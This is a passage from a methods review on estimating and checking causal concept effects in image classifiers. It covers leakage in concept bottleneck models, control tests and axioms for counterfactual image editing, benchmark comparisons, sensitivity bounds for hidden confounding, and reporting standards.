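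Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much extra information a predicted concept ĉ has about the class y, compared with the true label c:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. Suppose two species are equally common and neither has a crest, so the true crest label doesn't help identify the species. A model gives every bird of one species a crest score of 0.02 and every bird of the other 0.04. It correctly predicts "no crest" for all of them, so its concept accuracy is 100%. But the score also identifies the species every time, so its leakage is 1, the maximum.

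This matters for causal explanations because changing a leaky score changes more than the named concept. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its score for how aggressive the tumour looks may also carry information about whether the cancer has spread. A doctor who corrects the score would unknowingly alter that information too, and might attribute the whole change in the recommendation to the tumour's appearance.

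Rounding each score to yes or no removes much of the leakage, and Parisini and colleagues treat a model as free of it if the model is also trained separately on concepts and classes. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a lot about the digits. Species-level labels can also hide the problem, since a model that infers the tail colour from the bird's head can then get a leakage score of zero.

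*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage without a leakage formula. The researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer describe the images, and retrain the model. If its predictions depend on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance. Their own model passed, but a model built without human labels leaked strongly.

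### Is leakage always harmful?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because a list of concepts is rarely complete, and a model that can use only those concepts will be inaccurate. On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information fills the gaps in the list and stays separate from the part of the model that changes when a user corrects a concept.

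The main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values. Its training included a penalty for predicting the wrong species when the named concepts were set to their true values. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model that used only the concepts, and recognised the concepts about equally well. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for a species were the same as in the model without leakage, compared with 2.0 when it was trained without the penalty.

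This is good evidence that a leaky model can still respond sensibly to corrections. A causal explanation also requires the separation that Espinosa Zarlenga asks for, since it allows someone to change one concept without changing the others. But the extra 26 points of accuracy come from unnamed values, so for many birds the named concepts can't fully explain why the model chose that species.

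## How can an estimated effect be checked?

Researchers who estimate how glasses affect a classifier's score usually have no true value to compare the estimate with, because nobody can photograph the same face at the same instant with and without glasses. They do have one for pictures they build themselves, such as the coloured bars, but a method that works on bars may still fail on portraits. For natural images they have to rely on partial tests, which can expose a bad estimate but can't prove that an estimate is right.

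### Two control tests

Goyal and colleagues test their image generator on two concepts whose effects they roughly know in advance. The positive control is the class itself, because turning a 3 into a 7 must change the output of any classifier that can recognize digits. On the coloured digits, where the average change can't exceed 0.2, they measured 0.152. A much smaller number would have suggested that the generator couldn't draw the requested digit, in which case its estimates for other concepts would probably be too low.

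The negative control is a dummy mark that appears on each picture with a probability of one half, whatever the digit. The mark doesn't help predict the digit, so its effect on the classifier should be close to zero. Its measured effect was 0.003, and the generator's lowest estimate for colour was about 20 times as large. If the mark's measured effect had been as large as colour's, the estimate for colour would not have been trustworthy.

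Goyal and colleagues conclude that an estimate is probably badly wrong if it fails a control, but passing doesn't show that it is right. The controls are least able to detect confounding, because a random mark is unrelated to everything else in the picture. Suppose an auditor trains a separate generator for each concept in the invented street photographs, giving each one only the label for its own concept. The bicycle generator gives an effect of 0.8 and the random-mark generator gives 0, so both controls pass. But the car generator has learned to draw bicycles along with cars, so it gives an effect of 0.512 when the true effect is 0.

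A harder negative control would catch a generator that adds bicycles together with the mark. Before training the generator, the auditor could stamp the mark on 82% of the bicycle pictures and 18% of the others, leaving the classifier unchanged. The auditor could then measure the mark's true effect by stamping pictures by hand. This effect should be small because the classifier had no chance to learn from the mark. A generator that adds bicycles with the mark would again give an estimate of about 0.512.

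### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

Other tests examine the edited pictures without running the classifier. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) starts from three properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model. Let F(x, c, c′) be the edited version of picture x when its concepts change from c to c′.

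Composition means that an edit that changes no concept should return the same picture:

F(x, c, c) = x

If a portrait already shows glasses and someone asks for glasses, the portrait should come back as it was.

Effectiveness means that the edited picture has the concepts someone asked for:

concepts of F(x, c, c′) = c′

If the request was to remove the glasses and keep the hair brown, the new face should have no glasses and brown hair.

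Reversibility means that undoing an edit restores the original:

F(F(x, c, c′), c′, c) = x

Removing the glasses from a portrait and then adding them back should give the original portrait, with the same frames. This test is sometimes too strict, because a bare face doesn't show which frames the person wore, and a generator given only the edited picture may reasonably add a different pair.

Researchers measure composition and reversibility as the distance between two pictures, and effectiveness with a separate predictor that predicts the concepts from the edited picture. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a useless method that always returns the original picture gets a perfect score on composition and reversibility. Monteiro and colleagues tested this method on coloured digits. When they asked for a different digit, the predictor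 identified that digit only 10.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

They also included the opposite failure, a generator that ignores the original and draws a random picture with the requested labels. It produced the right digit 97.1% of the time, but its pictures were an average distance of 19.0 from the originals. An ordinary autoencoder did better on both measures, with the right digit 98.7% of the time and an average distance of 6.0. But after ten edits in a row that should have changed nothing, its average distance from the originals had grown to 17.4, so little of the original picture was left.

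For explaining a classifier, the difference in score between two pictures matters more than the distance between them, because a slight blur may not change the score and an invisible edit may change it a lot. Researchers can measure the change in score by running the classifier on each picture before and after an edit that should change nothing. If the score moves by 0.05 on average, they shouldn't put much trust in a concept effect of 0.04.

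Effectiveness can reveal confounding if the relevant concepts have labels. In one version of the coloured digits, each digit had its own narrow range of colours. Generators trained on these pictures tended to change the colour along with the digit, and for one autoencoder the average colour error rose from 1.3 to 10.7 percentage points. Resampling the training pictures to break the link reduced the error only to 6.4 points, because many combinations of digit and colour were missing. When 1% of the digits had random colours, resampling reduced the error to 2.3 points.

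The predictor can be confounded too. Monteiro and colleagues trained predictors on the data with 1% random colours, and these read digits with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 99.2% for predictors trained on balanced data. Resampling raised the first figure to 96.7%. The ranking of the generators barely changed, which is more reassuring for choosing a generator than for estimating the size of an effect.

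The car generator from the control tests could satisfy all three requirements and still remove bicycles along with cars. It returns the same picture when asked for a car that is already there. It removes the car when asked to, and when asked to put the car back, it restores both the car and any bicycle that disappeared with it. Only a bicycle predictor would expose the problem, so the auditor has to think of checking for bicycles after an edit meant to change only cars.

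*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter version of composition, in which the order of edits shouldn't matter. For example, adding glasses and then a smile should give the same face as adding both at once. This test can expose a generator that drifts slightly with each edit, but a generator that always returned the original picture would also pass, so it still needs a separate test of effectiveness.

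### What benchmarks of edited images find

In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) compared three types of generator on digits, CelebA portraits and brain scans. They left out reversibility because some edits can't be undone, and added measures of realism and of how little each edit changed. Hierarchical autoencoders did best on most measures. On CelebA, however, the labels had no effect on their edits until the researchers trained the autoencoders further with predictors, and the autoencoders failed on larger portraits of 256 by 256 pixels.

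Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, later tested the same type of generator, a hierarchical autoencoder, on the same four CelebA attributes. They measured effectiveness by the F1 score, which is 1 when a predictor finds every requested value and makes no false detections. The score was 0.122 for changes to baldness, compared with 0.611 in Melistas and colleagues' tests, and 0.246 for changes to age, compared with 0.654. The extra training may explain part of the gap, but the predictors also differed, so scores from separate benchmarks are hard to compare.

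In their main experiment, Vishnubhatla and colleagues compared two ways of editing with one large pretrained generator. Inversion goes through a noise pattern, as in Rasal and colleagues' method. Direct editing skips the noise pattern and moves the photograph step by step towards the new concepts. The table gives each method's effectiveness and the visual distance between the edited and original portraits, where 0 means no difference.

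| Concept changed | Effectiveness, inversion | Effectiveness, direct | Distance, inversion | Distance, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.369 | 0.078 |
| Gender | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Beard | 0.522 | 0.215 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Baldness | 0.405 | 0.039 | 0.397 | 0.049 |

For age and gender, direct editing was as effective as inversion and stayed much closer to the original. For baldness, direct editing had the smallest distance in the table because it rarely succeeded in making people bald. An auditor who looked only at the distances would choose this edit as the best and then find that baldness has almost no effect on the classifier. With a smaller generator that the researchers trained themselves, direct editing was more effective than inversion for all four concepts.

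That smaller generator also often produced much the same face whichever portrait it started from. Neither measure detects this fault, because the face has the requested concept and is no further from the original than we would expect from a proper edit. The average effect over a thousand portraits would then largely be the effect for that one face.

On brain scans, Vishnubhatla and colleagues could also measure how much of a requested change each method produced. They requested larger ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities that grow as the surrounding tissue shrinks. Inversion produced 82.1% of the requested increase in volume, and direct editing produced 46.8%. However, inversion badly distorted 15 of the 273 images, and direct editing none. After each method made a change and then reversed it, the distance from the original scan was 0.435 with inversion and 0.047 with direct editing.

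If a classifier's score rose in proportion to ventricle volume, direct editing would show less than half of the true effect, and dividing the result by 0.468 would correct it. This correction requires a proportional response. A classifier that reacts only above some threshold might show no effect after half the change.

Xing and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they edited chest X-rays to add or remove fluid around the lung. A hierarchical autoencoder made the requested change in 99.1% of the X-rays, but a predictor recognised the patient's original sex in only 77.1%. Their own generator made the change in only 65.9% but preserved the sex in 96.8%. Estimates of the fluid's effect based on the autoencoder's images could therefore include an effect of sex, while failed edits would pull estimates from the other generator towards zero.

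Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a good edit. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) leaves out scores for closeness to the original, because an edit can score well by spreading many tiny, uninformative changes over the whole picture. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) introduces SEAM-Bench, which has 316 pairs of descriptions that differ in one attribute, such as a colour or a material. An AI model estimates the probability that each unrelated attribute is present before and after the edit, and the preservation error is the average change in these estimates. Another 192 edits in the benchmark go towards or away from stereotypes. These matter for concept effects because a generator may add a concept more easily to some people than to others.

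Checking a total effect also requires checking whether the other concepts changed as the causal graph implies. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) describes a substitute check for real X-rays, where the true consequences of a change are unknown. For portraits, the check would involve making a face old, reading the hair colour from the new picture, and using a separate predictor to guess the age from the hair colour alone. The edit passes if the guess is usually "old". But the predictor is trained on the same labels as everything else, so a generator that turned the hair grey would still pass even if age and grey hair went together only because of how two magazines chose their portraits.

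Researchers can also test a method by planting a bias in a classifier and checking whether the method detects it, as the CHIME thesis did with kitchen utensils. Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lung, using training data that linked the fluid increasingly strongly to the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Changing only the direction then changed 11% of diagnoses with no planted link and 47% with the strongest. This share closely followed the strength of the link (a rank correlation of 0.94). Ordinary accuracy tests on real X-rays from the same biased source did not clearly reveal the bias.

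This is good evidence that edited images can rank classifiers by how much they rely on a concept. The percentages are less certain. The 11% could be a real effect of direction, but these edits sometimes also altered the signs of fluid, which would change the diagnosis too.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical test can confirm their assumption that hidden confounding is unimportant. Sensitivity analysis instead calculates how much hidden confounding would cancel the result. They didn't do this for their estimates, though the simplest version needs only a multiplication.

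Suppose an auditor of the invented street photographs has labels for cars and nothing else, and takes the conditional difference, 0.512, as the effect of cars. A hidden feature that raises the score by the same amount with or without a car would add a false effect of

(how much more common the feature is in pictures with cars) × (how much it raises the score)

To cancel the whole estimate, this product must be 0.512. The classifier's scores run from 0.1 to 0.9, so no feature can raise them by more than 0.8. The hidden feature must therefore be at least 0.512 / 0.8 = 64 percentage points more common in pictures with cars. Bicycles meet this minimum exactly, since they appear in 82% of the pictures with cars and 18% of the rest. An estimate of 0.05 would be much easier to cancel, because a feature that was 25 points more common with cars and raised the score by 0.2 would be enough.

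The calculation doesn't show whether such a feature exists. Auditors have to judge that from what they know about the pictures, and they can use the labelled concepts as a guide. If the strongest labelled concept would produce a false effect of only 0.03, an unlabelled feature would have to be much stronger to explain away an estimate of 0.3.

The same multiplication works for side effects of editing. If adding a smile also adds glasses to 8% of the faces, and glasses raise the score by 0.5, the glasses contribute 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 to the apparent effect of smiling. In this case, auditors can measure both numbers instead of guessing them.

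Auditors who can't defend a single number can give bounds, the lowest and highest effects that fit the data. Half the street photographs have a car, and their average score is 0.756. Nobody knows what the other half would score with a car added, but each score must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The average with a car in every picture is therefore between 0.5 × 0.756 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.428 and 0.5 × 0.756 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.828. By the same reasoning, the average with no cars is between 0.172 and 0.572. The effect of cars must therefore lie between 0.428 − 0.572 = −0.144 and 0.828 − 0.172 = 0.656.

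This interval contains the true effect, 0, but it is too wide to show whether cars raise or lower the score. Further assumptions narrow it. An auditor who is confident that hidden features add or subtract at most 0.2 can report an effect between 0.312 and 0.712. That range excludes the true effect because the bicycles contribute 0.512, more than the assumed limit, but readers can see which assumption to dispute. Bounds can also cover uncertainty about the equations between concepts, as in the intervals that Bjøru and colleagues computed.

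### Matching the claim to the evidence

Researchers can draw an unjustified conclusion even from a sound estimate. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should say exactly which quantity they want to know, then check whether their evidence can determine it. They rely on Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals, in which evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. Their examples come from language models. If a model's activations predict that it will refuse a request, they may still not cause the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they do have an effect under the conditions tested, but other mechanisms may also contribute, and the effect may differ on new prompts.

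The distinction applies to three sentences that often appear in descriptions of image classifiers.

The claim that portraits with glasses get higher "woman" scores describes an association, so labels and scores are enough to support it. Confounding can't make it false, because it includes no explanation for the higher scores. But it doesn't justify saying that the classifier uses glasses.

The claim "Adding glasses to portraits raises the average 'woman' score" is interventional. Testing it requires edited pictures, or labels and the assumption that they cover every confounder. Good evidence for the claim still wouldn't show that glasses are the classifier's main cue, or that they would have the same effect in another collection.

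The claim "Without the glasses, this portrait would have scored 0.40 instead of 0.88" is counterfactual. Running the classifier on an edited portrait gives the score for that file, but the edit may not show the face as it would really have looked. Joshi and colleagues consider most claims of this kind impossible to verify without controlled data. The paired photographs of moles with and without surgical ink come close to such data, but few concepts are as easy to add to the same subject.

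Even the right kind of evidence can be consistent with several answers. For example, if the tone and topic of a text always change together, no method can learn from those texts which change had which effect. An image editor that makes every face look older when it adds glasses creates the same problem. More portraits edited this way wouldn't solve it, but a few pictures in which only the glasses change might.

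An estimate that falls short of this standard can still help in practical work, such as comparing classifiers. Xing and colleagues think their data probably contain hidden confounders, yet their edits ranked the biased classifiers well. That result supports the claim that one classifier relies on the direction of the X-ray more than another, but not that direction alone decides 47% of the diagnoses.

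### What to report with an effect

Without some details of how researchers measured it, a number such as 0.3 can't be checked or compared with another. A report of a concept effect should state:

- The population: which pictures the average covers, and how many. Grey hair affected the predicted age group much more often for men than for women in the study by Bjøru and colleagues, so an overall figure depends on the mix.
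- The intervention: the old and new values of the concept, the method of editing, and how much of the change appeared in the pictures. With labels alone, the report should say that nobody changed the pictures and list the concepts used for adjustment.
- What stayed fixed: which other concepts the researchers tried to hold constant, and how well they succeeded. This also applies to edits inside a network, since Canizales and colleagues note that erasing one concept from the activations can change the strength of others.
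- The concept graph: which concepts could change as a consequence, and whether each arrow came from data, an expert or a language model. If the effect is direct or indirect, the report should also name the mediator.
- The controls: the results for a concept that must matter, for one that must not, and for an edit that should change nothing, all in the same units as the effect. The report should include failed edits too, because dropping them changes the population.
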